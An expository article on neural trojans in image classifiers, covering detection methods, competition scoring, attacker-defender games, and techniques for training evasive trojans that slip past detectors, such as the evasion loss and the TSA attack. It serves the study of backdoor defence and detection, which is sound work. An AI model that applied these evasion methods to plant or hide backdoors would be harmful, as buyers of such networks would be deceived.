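# Evasive trojans and whether trojan detection scores hold against adaptive attackers

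## Trojans, detectors and how a competition scores them

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has hidden in a trained neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its user expects. Training is expensive, so many organisations pay someone else to do it or download a trained network from a public library. They risk getting a trojaned network because they can't see how it was trained. A trojan detector scores how likely a network is to contain a trojan. Since 2020, public competitions have ranked detectors on large collections of clean and trojaned networks. The organisers choose the trojans in these collections, but a real attacker may use different ones, including evasive trojans, which leave the network hard to tell from a clean one.

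### A digit classifier with a trojan

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Small networks classify them with about 99% accuracy. Suppose one of these networks usually classifies digits correctly but outputs "8", the attacker's target label, whenever an image contains a small patch of bright pixels, whatever the digit. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) uses a network of this sort as its illustration.

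Planting such a trojan takes little skill. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the basic recipe: copy some of the training images, stamp the trigger on the copies, change their labels to the one the attacker wants, and train on the mixture. In one version their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Compared with an honest network, the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. On images with the bright pixel, the networks missed the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Gu and colleagues then did the same with traffic signs. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their network classified the picture as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the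 note off again.)

These numbers explain why an ordinary accuracy test misses a trojan. A buyer can check the network on labelled images kept back for testing, but none of those images contains the trigger, so the trojaned network passes. The buyer also can't find the trigger by trying candidates one by one. A black-and-white patch of 4 by 4 pixels can have 65,536 patterns and sit in 625 positions on an MNIST image, which gives about 41 million candidates. The attacker could also use another size, shades of grey, or a trigger that isn't a patch.

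Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the main alternative, the blended trigger, which lies faintly over the entire image. They mixed a pattern $k$ into an image $x$, pixel by pixel, at a ratio $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$x' = \alpha \cdot k + (1-\alpha) \cdot x$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. One of their patterns was a picture of Hello Kitty and another was random noise, which people find harder to notice at the same strength. The attacker can poison the training data with a faint version of the pattern and use a stronger one later, when nobody is inspecting the images. The same formula describes a patch if $\alpha$ is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 for pixels outside it.

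The standard measure of whether a trojan works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. For the digit classifier, it is the share of patched digits that the network classifies as "8". Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), trained an MNIST network with a white 4-by-4 square as the trigger and reached an attack success rate of 99.90%. The network's accuracy on clean digits was 98.54%, compared with 98.88% for a version without the trojan.

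A trojan can also be too easy to set off, so Chen and colleagues measured how often a wrong pattern produced the target label, aiming for zero. A trojan's specificity is the degree to which it responds to its own trigger and ignores similar patterns. Low specificity helps the defender, because even a poor guess at the trigger will then set off the trojan.

### What each kind of detector looks for

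A detector has the network and usually some clean images, but no triggered images, so it must rely on some trace that the trojan leaves in the network's behaviour or parameters. An attacker evades the detector by removing that trace.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the output. Neural Cleanse, the detector that Wang and colleagues built, takes each possible label in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that forces clean images to that label. The search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which plays the part of the pixel-by-pixel $\alpha$ above, to minimise

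$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term measures how far the network $f$ is from giving the label $y_t$ on the altered image $x'$. The second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ balances the two. For a digit classifier, the search yields ten patterns, one for each label. Turning every digit into a 3 normally takes a large change to the image, but if the attacker has planted a trojan that targets 8, a patch like the attacker's is enough to turn every digit into an 8. In the MNIST network of Wang and colleagues, the true trigger was 16 pixels in size, and the search recovered one of size 12 in the same place.

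A trojan's trace is therefore one label that an abnormally small pattern can make the network output. To decide what counts as abnormal, Neural Cleanse takes the distance of each pattern's size from the median size and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. It marks a label as trojaned if the label's pattern is smaller than the median and the result is above 2. If the ten patterns have a median size of 60 and a median distance of 10, a pattern of size 12 gets 48 divided by 14.8, or about 3.2, so its label is marked as trojaned.

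A large trigger weakens this trace. A blend at $\alpha = 0.2$ over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has a size of 157, far more than 16. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, ran Neural Cleanse on networks trained on small colour photographs and trojaned with patches of increasing size. Neural Cleanse detected every trojan whose patch covered at most 4% of the image and none whose patch covered more than 6%.

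Liu and colleagues' own detector, ABS (for "artificial brain stimulation"), sets the activation of individual neurons to a range of values and records how the outputs change. A neuron is suspect if it strongly raises the output for one label regardless of the image. Some benign neurons also do this because they encode a feature that is distinctive of one class, so ABS next tries to reconstruct a trigger that works through the suspect neuron, and reports a trojan only if it finds one. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the method assumes a single neuron has that much control over a label, and that a trojan which works only through a group of interacting neurons could defeat the detector.

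Meta-classifiers learn to detect trojans from examples rather than from a theory of what trojans do. Their builders train many clean and trojaned networks, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. MNTD, the detector from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), feeds each network a set of tuned inputs and classifies the outputs. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) also feeds fixed patterns to a network and analyses the outputs. The trace they detect is whatever difference in the outputs separates the trojaned examples from the clean ones. An attacker therefore has no single quantity to suppress and must make the outputs as a whole resemble those of clean networks. The defender needs examples that resemble the attacker's trojaned networks.

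Weight analysis examines the network's parameters and needs no inputs. Training on triggered images moves some parameters away from where clean training would have left them, and weight analysis tries to detect this shift statistically. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual features, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and norm of each layer, or the singular values of its weight matrix. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) also uses weight analysis. In the linear approach, as Reese and colleagues describe it, each network's parameters form one long list of numbers, and a linear classifier separates clean lists from trojaned ones. The method first sorts the parameters within each layer, because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes, and two equivalent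 networks could otherwise look quite different.

Most weight-analysis detectors also learn from labelled networks, so they overlap with meta-classifiers. They differ in that they can detect a trojan from the network's parameters even when its outputs are ordinary on every test input.

### From a pile of networks to a ranking

Competition organisers train hundreds or thousands of networks and plant trojans in about half. They publish some of these networks as a training set, each labelled clean or trojaned, which teams use to build and tune their detectors. They keep the labels for the test set hidden. Each detector scores the test networks, and the organisers compare the scores with the hidden labels and rank the teams on a leaderboard.

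Organisers limit submissions because a team with unlimited attempts would learn about the test set by keeping every change that raised its score. According to its *FAQ*, the Trojan Detection Challenge allowed five submissions a day on a separate validation set for development and five in total on the test set.

The leaderboard ranks detectors by a single number, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned networks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned network with a clean one, and the trojaned network scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is about 89%. A detector that guesses at random gets about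 50%, and one that scores every trojaned network above every clean one gets 100%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten would leave it at 89%. The AUROC also does not give a user with a single network a threshold for accepting or rejecting that network. The attacker's ideal is an AUROC of 50%. If it is far below 50%, trojaned networks reliably score lower than clean ones, and a defender who notices this can reverse the detector's ranking.

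### The two competitions

TrojAI is a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in February 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated 23 January 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran without internet access on networks the teams had never seen. The rounds began with image classifiers and went on to text, malware detection, game-playing agents and large language models. The test team produced 19,264 networks in total, roughly half of them with trojans. The early leaderboards ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities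 to avoid the penalty, and the programme eventually switched to AUROC.

The other competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, was part of NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference. It ran from July to early November with a prize pool of $50,000. For the detection track, Mazeika and colleagues trained 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned with patch or blended triggers, on four image collections. They altered the standard training procedure to make the trojans harder to find. The baselines were Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD. The official rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) barred teams from training additional networks from scratch, so that those with more computing power would gain no advantage. They also banned the use of loopholes that the organisers could easily have fixed, such as a leftover counter in a network's file that happened to differ between clean and trojaned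 networks.

The Challenge also introduced a track for attackers. Each entrant received a list of 200 trojans to plant in MNIST networks and tried to make the networks pass as clean under a set of detectors. Every trojan had to have an attack success rate above 97%. In a final round, teams ran their detectors on new networks that the organisers had made with one of the best of these attacks.

The main detectors are public. An attacker can look up how Neural Cleanse measures a pattern or which statistics a weight analysis collects, and can run the same checks before releasing a network. A high detection score may therefore not hold against an attacker who has read the detector's paper.

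## Average score, worst case and who moves last

A leaderboard number is an average. The organisers choose an attack distribution $P$, the mix of trojan types and training procedures from which they draw the test set's trojaned networks. Write $s(D,a)$ for how well a detector $D$ does on trojans made by attack $a$. The leaderboard number estimates the expected score

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\,[\,s(D,a)\,]$$

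A real attacker doesn't draw from $P$. They choose from the set $A$ of all the attacks they could carry out, and if they know the detector, they choose the attack on which it does worst. The detector's score against them is

$$\min_{a\in A}\, s(D,a)$$

Suppose three types of trojan make up 50%, 45% and 5% of a test set's trojaned networks, and a detector catches 99%, 98% and 20% of them. Its average detection rate is 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 94.6%. Against an attacker who always uses the rarest type, it catches only 20% of the trojans. This weakness barely affects the average, which would still be 93.6% if the detector missed every trojan of that type.

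AUROC works the same way, because it compares trojaned networks with clean ones pair by pair. On a mixed test set, it is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each trojan type. If an otherwise perfect detector can't distinguish 5% of the trojaned networks from clean ones, its AUROC falls by only 2.5 points.

A nearly perfect score rules out a weak spot of this kind inside the test set. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winner of the Trojan Detection Challenge's detection track scored 99.98% on 1,000 test networks, about half of them trojaned. A single trojaned network ranked in the middle of the clean ones would have lowered the score by 0.1 points, so the winner had no such miss. But attacks the organisers left out of the test set can't affect the score, however badly the detector does on them. Every trojan in the Challenge sent all triggered images to one label. TrojAI's image rounds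 were broader. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that worked only on one class of image, in one place or in one colour, and others that tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. But they left out trojans hidden in a network's architecture, reasoning that a buyer can find those by inspecting the network's definition, and their text rounds had no counterpart to the photo filter. These are sensible choices for a competition, but an attacker can still use the trojans they exclude.

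An attacker who can run the detector can also keep training trojaned networks until one passes, then release that one. If the detector catches 98% of some type of trojan and its misses are random, this takes about 50 networks on average. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends a scoring method that accounts for repeated attempts in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an ordinary trained network err. For each image, the evaluator should count whichever attack works best on that image, rather than the one attack that works best on average.

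### The case for averages

Organisers still have a good reason to publish the average, because they can compute it. Nobody can list every attack in $A$, so a published "worst case" is only the worst that somebody found, and it depends on how hard they looked. A detector can look robust because its developers attacked it badly. An average over a fixed set of networks gives every team the same test, and other teams can repeat it.

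Detection results are hard to compare without common tests. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on defences against trojans and found so many different datasets, metrics and assumptions that they called for standard benchmarks. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The papers most often used the patch and blended trojans of 2017, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021.

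The other defence of averages is that real attackers may be lazy, or may never have heard of the detector. The evidence comes from a neighbouring field, network intrusion detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues under the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients". They looked for a real attacker who had used a model's gradients to craft an attack and couldn't identify one. (A gradient shows how to change an input, or a network, to lower a detector's score.) *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point, on the grounds that an intruder can't see the gradients of the victim's model and the victim doesn't let outsiders query it.

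Those reasons don't apply to trojans. The attacker trained the network and so has all its gradients, and researchers usually publish their detectors. In February 2026, for example, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* presented research towards a practical scanner for language models whose parameters are public. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence here, because a trojan that evades every scan isn't counted.

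Researchers working on other defences disagree about how much a test against an attacker unaware of the defence is worth. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which is about protecting Google's Gemini models from malicious instructions planted in the material they process, calls such tests valuable as a baseline. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in reviewing one defence, calls the test interesting only as a sanity check and recommends keeping the results out of a paper's main body. That judgement seems too harsh for a competition meant to rank methods, but it is about right for a claim that a detector will stop a determined attacker.

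### Three games

How well a detector can do against a determined attacker depends on who moves last. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that the defender gains a lot when the attacker must go first. An attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Once the attack depends on the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules might have spared the field a cycle in which researchers published detectors and others promptly broke them.

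The same reasoning applies to trojans, with whole networks in place of inputs. It gives three games:

- In the fixed-detector game, the defender publishes a detector and the attacker then trains a trojan against it.
- In the retraining game, the attacker commits to a way of making trojans. The defender then takes a known design, such as a meta-classifier, and fits its parameters to labelled examples of the attacker's networks.
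- In the new-detector game, the attacker also commits first, but defenders may use the examples to build any detector they can think of.

Let $M_\theta$ be a detector of design $M$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of all detectors that defenders could build, including every $M_\theta$. If both sides play as well as possible, the detection scores are

$$V_{\text{fixed}}=\max_{\theta}\min_{a\in A} s(M_\theta,a)$$

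$$V_{\text{retrained}}=\min_{a\in A}\max_{\theta} s(M_\theta,a)$$

$$V_{\text{new}}=\min_{a\in A}\max_{D\in\mathcal{D}} s(D,a)$$

The player on the left moves first, and the player on the right responds to that move. The three values always stand in the same order:

$$V_{\text{fixed}}\;\le\;V_{\text{retrained}}\;\le\;V_{\text{new}}$$

The left-hand inequality is the general rule that max-min is at most min-max. To prove it, pick any parameters $\theta_0$ and any attack $a_0$. The worst score of $M_{\theta_0}$ over all attacks is at most its score on $a_0$, which in turn is at most the best score that any parameters achieve on $a_0$:

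$$\min_{a} s(M_{\theta_0},a)\;\le\; s(M_{\theta_0},a_0)\;\le\;\max_{\theta} s(M_\theta,a_0)$$

This holds for every choice of $\theta_0$ and $a_0$, so it holds for the $\theta_0$ that makes the left side largest and the $a_0$ that makes the right side smallest. The right-hand inequality holds because defenders in the new-detector game can still choose any $M_\theta$, and extra options can't lower their best score.

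An invented example with three trojans and three detectors shows how much the values can differ. The entries are AUROCs, so 50% is chance level.

| | Trojan A | Trojan B | Trojan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-classifier, setting 1 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Meta-classifier, setting 2 | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Weight analysis | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Suppose the attacker knows how to make only trojans A and B. If the defender has to publish a setting of the meta-classifier first, the attacker picks the trojan that this setting misses, and the score is 50%. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks the matching setting and scores 95%. Suppose the attacker then discovers trojan C. Retraining the meta-classifier no longer helps because both settings are at chance on trojan C, but a defender who builds the weight analysis detects it perfectly.

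So "retraining fails against trojan C" and "a new detector catches trojan C every time" are both true. The first refers to the best score in the top two rows of the last column, and the second to the best score in the whole column. The same pattern appeared with real networks in the Challenge of 2022. The winning evasive trojans reduced a retrained MNTD to chance, and new detectors then reached 100% on trojans made with one of the winning methods.

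Secrecy can also help the defender. If the defender picks one of the two settings by coin toss and hides the result, the expected score is 72.5% whichever trojan an attacker limited to A and B chooses. The defender loses this advantage if the detector is published with its setting.

*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu et al., 2024) measured how much the last move matters. An attacker and the detector MNTD took turns for 20 rounds, each retraining against the other. On MNIST networks with patch triggers, MNTD had an AUROC of 99.8% against standard trojans. This fell to 0% when the attacker moved last and to 62.3% when MNTD did.

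Reversing MNTD's ranking would have turned the 0% into 100% on the same networks. This doesn't help the defender in the fixed-detector game, because the attacker moves last. In the retraining game, it means the design could do better than 62.3%, which is the result of one particular round of retraining. The $\max$ in the formulas is an ideal, and a real defender with limited examples may do much worse.

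### What each side knows

The order of moves is only part of the rules. The players also need information to make use of their turn.

| Game | What the attacker knows | What the defender has |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector | The detector's code and parameters; what clean networks look like | The finished detector, the suspect network and some clean images |
| Retrained detector | The design, but not the parameters the defender will fit; what clean networks look like | Labelled examples of the attacker's trojaned networks and of clean ones |
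| New detector | Existing detectors, but not the one that defenders will build | The same labelled examples and a free choice of design |

An attacker in the retraining game can partly make up for not knowing the detector's final parameters. In Sahabandu and colleagues' version, the attacker trains a stand-in for the defender's detector and practises against it. In the Challenge's evasive track, entrants received a sample of clean networks to imitate. The server then trained MNTD on their submissions and on other clean networks they had not seen.

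Security researchers usually sort an attacker's or defender's knowledge of a network into three levels. In the scheme of Abad and colleagues, a white-box player has the network's parameters, training details and training data, a black-box player can only feed in inputs and look at outputs, and a grey-box player has some level of knowledge in between. The seller of a trojaned network is a white-box attacker, while the buyer is usually a grey-box defender who has the parameters but not the training data.

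Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, rank defenders more finely by the information they have, for trojans planted by altering training data. The weakest defender has the trained network and some clean samples. The second has the suspect training data itself, the third also knows the exact distribution of clean data, and the strongest also knows the distribution of the attacker's poisoned data. Each can do at least as well as the one before. Under the paper's worst-case standard, a detector succeeds only if its error stays below a limit for every allowed pair of clean and poisoned distributions. They prove that a detector with no knowledge of the attacker can't meet this standard except in very small problems.

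Some standards fall between the average and the worst case. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has to spot the trigger when it arrives as an input, which is a different task from scanning a network. The attacker knows the detection method and may choose any altered function that fits the rules, but has to use a trigger drawn at random. The score is therefore an average over triggers and a worst case over everything else. They argue that hiding a trojan would be too easy if the trigger didn't have to be random. The Challenge restricted its entrants in a similar way with its list of assigned trojans.

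A buyer who scans one downloaded network with a published detector is in the fixed-detector game. The attacker could have read the detector's code before uploading the network, and the buyer has no labelled examples of that attacker's work. Reese and colleagues report that some later TrojAI rounds came closer to the buyer's position by giving teams only one clean and one trojaned network to learn from.

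The buyer has the last move because the downloaded network no longer changes, so the buyer can keep it and scan it again next year with a detector that didn't exist when the attacker trained it. But the buyer still has no labelled examples. A public model library is better placed if its staff have already traced several trojaned uploads to one source, because they can retrain a detector on those uploads and scan the rest, as in the retraining game.

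### From a high score to a safe network

People who rely on a leaderboard score reason roughly as follows.

1. The detector scored close to 100% on hidden networks drawn from $P$. The leaderboard establishes this.
2. It would do as well on fresh networks from $P$. This can fail if teams tune their detectors to the test set. TrojAI teams could submit about every 12 hours, so NIST kept a further holdout set to check for it.
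3. It would do as well on types of trojan that $P$ leaves out. Researchers test this by running detectors on attacks that the organisers didn't sample.
4. An attacker who knows the detector can't train a working trojan that it misses. Experiments with evasive trojans test this, and so do the adaptive attacks that some authors run on their own detectors.
5. Therefore a network that passes the scan is almost certainly clean.

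A leaderboard with a good holdout set supports the first two steps but provides no direct evidence for the next two. Someone who gives up step 4 can still make the weaker claim that defenders will catch up once they have examples of the new trojans. One version of this claim is that refitting an existing design to the examples is enough. Attacks on a retrained MNTD are a test of this version. The other version is that defenders may need a new design but can always find one. The Challenge's final round is evidence for this second version, but theorems about undetectable trojans limit how far it can hold.

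## Training a trojaned network to resemble a clean one

Evading one detector doesn't protect an attacker from the others. In 2022 Sahabandu and colleagues trained trojaned networks and a detector in alternation, until the trojans got past that detector every time. But their MNIST network classified only 95.36% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.12% for a clean network, so a buyer who simply measured accuracy might have become suspicious. (On two other image collections, accuracy hardly suffered.)

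An attacker who doesn't know which detector the buyer will run can train the trojaned network to resemble a clean one in as many respects as possible, so that there is little for any detector to find.

### An evasion loss in three parts

Mazeika and colleagues trained the Challenge's trojans in this way, and described the method in a companion paper, *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*, which they submitted to ICLR 2023, another major machine-learning conference. A Chinese blog post, *论文阅读笔记* ("Paper Reading Notes"), summarises the submission and its reviews. The attacker controls the whole of training and hands over only the finished network. They first train a clean network $g$, then continue training a copy of it, $f$, to minimise

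$$L_{\text{task}}+L_{\text{trojan}}+L_{\text{evasion}}$$

The task loss trains the network to label clean images correctly, and the trojan loss trains it to give triggered images the attacker's label. The evasion loss is new and combines distribution matching, specificity and randomisation.

Distribution matching aims to make trojaned networks, as a group, look like clean networks as a group. The attacker could train a rival network to tell the groups apart and then train the trojans to fool it, but Mazeika and colleagues judged this too expensive. They drew instead on the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another:

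$$W_1(F,G)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(f,g)\sim\gamma}\,[\,d(f,g)\,]$$

Here $F$ and $G$ are the distributions of trojaned and clean networks, $\gamma$ is a way of pairing members of one with members of the other, and $d$ measures how much two networks differ. The infimum is the lowest average difference over all pairings. One reviewer complained that the submission didn't explain how it approximated this infimum. Presumably it pairs each trojaned network with the clean network it started from. The average difference between these pairs can't be lower than the infimum, so making it small also makes the Wasserstein distance small. The loss compares the paired networks' parameters and their logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Minimizing this loss reduces both the unusual outputs used by a meta-classifier to detect trojans and the shift in parameters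 used by weight analysis.

Specificity protects a trojan against a defender who tries random triggers, some of which will set off a trojan of low specificity. The submission included a detector that inserts random triggers into images, averages the network's predicted probabilities and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The entropy is 3.3 bits when all ten digits are equally likely. If the random triggers keep setting off a trojan, so that "8" gets 90% of the probability and the other digits share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 0.8 bits.

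Earlier attackers trained their networks to give the correct label on images with a wrong trigger. But a network that labels all such images correctly stands out, because clean networks get some of them wrong. Mazeika and colleagues instead trained each trojaned network to match its clean partner's outputs on these images, including the mistakes.

Randomisation fixes a problem caused by distribution matching. With the matching loss alone, each network's parameters changed only slightly from their starting values, but the changes followed a common pattern across networks. As a result, logistic regression on summary statistics of the parameters easily detected the trojans.

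Such small shifts can add up across many statistics. Suppose a detector collects 100 independent, normally distributed statistics, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among clean networks, and every trojan raises each statistic by 0.3. Any one statistic alone has an AUROC of about 58%. But the sum of all 100 rises by 30 and has a standard deviation of 10, so its AUROC is about 98%.

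The randomisation loss therefore gives each network its own random direction, fixed when training starts, and rewards it for moving that way. The loss applies to the summary statistics because applying it to every parameter would constrain training too much. In the invented example, suppose each statistic now goes up or down by 0.3 at random, differently in every network. A linear detector can no longer use the sum to spot trojaned networks. However, the trojaned networks are still slightly more spread out than the clean ones, so another type of detector may still pick up the drift. One that added up the squares of the statistics would reach about 67%.

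### What the evasive trojans achieved

Mazeika and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, on two collections of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on German traffic signs (GTSRB). According to *论文阅读笔记*, they trained more than 6,000 networks, with 250 clean and 250 trojaned networks in each setting, and used both patch and blended triggers. The six detectors were a measure of accuracy on clean images alone, the random-trigger test, Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD and "Param", the logistic regression on parameter statistics. Defenders had labelled examples of the evasive trojans and retrained MNTD and Param on them.

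The evasive trojans had about the same attack success rate and clean accuracy as standard ones, but were harder to detect overall. In their paper on the Challenge, Mazeika and colleagues report that on MNIST the best of three detectors (the accuracy check, the random-trigger test and a retrained MNTD) had an AUROC of 94.1% on standard trojans and 73.9% on evasive ones, even though this version of the attack left out the randomisation loss. On the detection track's networks, which covered all four image collections, Neural Cleanse scored 73.7%, MNTD 63.4% and ABS 62.9%. These scores are well above the 50% an attacker wants, but too low for a buyer to rely on.

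The evasive trojans were also harder to reverse-engineer, although this was not a design goal. On networks already known to contain a trojan, Neural Cleanse's accuracy at identifying the target label fell from nearly perfect for standard trojans to nearly random for evasive ones. For the trigger's position, the overlap between the recovered patch and the real one stayed about the same for Neural Cleanse and ABS but fell for MNTD and Param.

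The reviewers pointed out that the submission didn't compare its method with any of the evasive trojans other researchers had already built for attackers who control training. They also objected to its use of the patch and blended attacks from 2017, which many papers had shown to be easy to detect and which assume an attacker who can only tamper with the training data. These are fair criticisms of any claim to have improved on earlier evasion methods, but they don't change the finding that these detectors do worse on the new trojans.

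The complaint that the detectors were dated matters more, because a trojan is only known to evade the detectors it has been tested against. For example, the Challenge's winning detector was nearly perfect on the networks where Neural Cleanse did poorly. A reviewer also asked why the loss matched only the final outputs, when the layer before them also carries information, and whether a buyer could remove the trojan with some further training.

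Another reviewer noticed that standard trojans apparently evaded Param better than the evasive ones, and that the submission didn't explain why. The shared drift may be the reason. Networks trained from scratch end up far apart, and this variation may hide the changes a trojan makes. Networks fine-tuned from clean partners under a matching loss move less but more uniformly, which is easier for a linear classifier to detect. If so, randomisation reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

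### The distance between two tasks

A different approach is to ask how similar a trojaned network could possibly be to a clean one, given that it has to misbehave on triggered inputs. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, compared the tasks that the two networks carry out. They treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and define the distance between two tasks as

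$$d(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}')=\sup_{h}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[h(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}[h(x,y)]\big)$$

where $h$ can be any function with values between 0 and 1. One can think of $h$ as a judge who sees a single pair and scores how much it looks like the work of $\mathcal{D}$. The distance is the largest gap in average score that any judge can achieve. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if a judge can always tell them apart.

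The clean task $\mathcal{D}_P$ consists of ordinary inputs with their usual labels. In the trojaned task $\mathcal{D}_T$, triggered inputs have the trojan's labels. Each triggered input is $\beta$ times as probable as its original is in ordinary data, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The attacker sets the share of poisoned training data by choosing $\beta$. Tang and colleagues call the distance between $\mathcal{D}_P$ and $\mathcal{D}_T$ the backdoor distance.

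They also tightened the usual definition of a trojan by requiring that a clean network not give the target label on the triggered input. Without this requirement, a "trigger" could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8, and every clean digit classifier would count as trojaned.

Their theorem for computing the distance says that only triggered inputs matter. Let $T$ be the set of triggered inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of labels. If triggered inputs are at least as common in the trojaned task as in the clean one, then

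$$d(\mathcal{D}_P,\mathcal{D}_T)=\int_{T\times\mathcal{Y}}\max\big(\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{D}_T}(x,y)-\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{D}_P}(x,y),\;0\big)$$

Both distributions sum to one, so the total probability gained by some pairs in the trojaned task equals the total lost by others, and the distance between the distributions equals that gain. Adding triggered inputs proportionally lowers the probability of all other pairs, so only pairs in $T$ gain probability.

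Suppose a trojan works on images that make up 10% of ordinary data, and $\beta$ is 0.1, so that triggered images have a weight of 1%. If triggered images practically never occur in ordinary data, the whole 1% is a gain and the distance is about 0.01, whatever labels the network gives them. If they also make up 1% of ordinary data, the distance depends only on the labels. For example, if the clean network gives the target label a probability of 45% and the correct label 55%, and the trojaned network swaps these probabilities, the gain is a tenth of 1% and the distance is 0.001.

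The distance is therefore small only if the triggered images could pass for ordinary data and the trojaned network's outputs are close to those of a clean network. Tang and colleagues divide the distance by its approximate maximum, 0.01 in this example, so that trojans with different settings can be compared. The resulting values for the two cases are about 1 and 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, they estimated this ratio for five earlier attacks, using a generative network to calculate the probability of each image. The ratio was 0.98 for the patch attack of Gu and colleagues and 0.99 for SIG, which lays a faint wave over the image. It was 1.00 for both CB, which merges two ordinary images into one, and IAB, which makes a different trigger for each image. Each of these attacks was designed to evade a particular kind of inspection, but was conspicuous in other ways. CB, for example, uses only benign features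 to get past detectors such as ABS, but a picture merged from two others is extremely unlikely in ordinary data. Only WB, which keeps the network's internal representations of triggered and clean images close together, had a noticeably lower ratio, at 0.67.

### The TSA attack

Tang and colleagues' own attack, TSA (for "task similarity analysis"), reached 0.37. A very small change to an image can push it close to a clean network's boundary between two classes, and TSA uses triggers that do this. A clean network still labels a triggered image correctly, but only just, so the trojan has to move the boundary only slightly. TSA also keeps the network's outputs on all other inputs close to a clean network's, and favours triggers that are easy to learn. With the fewest poisoned examples they tried, its attack success rate was 79%, while none of the five earlier attacks exceeded 46%.

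They then ran six detectors against all six attacks on four image collections, using 800 clean and 4,800 trojaned networks. K-ARM is a faster form of trigger inversion that did well in TrojAI. TND checks whether the perturbation that fools a network on all images is unusually similar to those that fool it on single images. SCAn and AC check whether the images assigned to one class form two groups in the network's internal representations. Both require the defender to have a batch of inputs that includes some triggered ones. The table shows each detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Half of the 400 networks in each test were clean, so guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

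| Detector | Patch | SIG | WB | CB | IAB | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-ARM | 100% | 61.75% | 79.5% | 57.25% | 80.25% | 59.25% |
| MNTD | 100% | 99.75% | 86% | 100% | 98.25% | 51.25% |
| ABS | 100% | 95.5% | 59.75% | 62.75% | 58.75% | 51% |
| TND | 100% | 99.75% | 67% | 73.75% | 53% | 48.75% |
| SCAn | 100% | 100% | 70.25% | 95.25% | 74.25% | 63.25% |
| AC | 98% | 99% | 59.75% | 90% | 65.75% | 55.25% |

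MNTD was at least 86% accurate on every earlier attack but no better than chance on TSA. SCAn and K-ARM did somewhat better than chance on TSA, so existing detectors could still pick up some trace of it. TSA led the Challenge's evasive track when Tang and colleagues submitted their paper.

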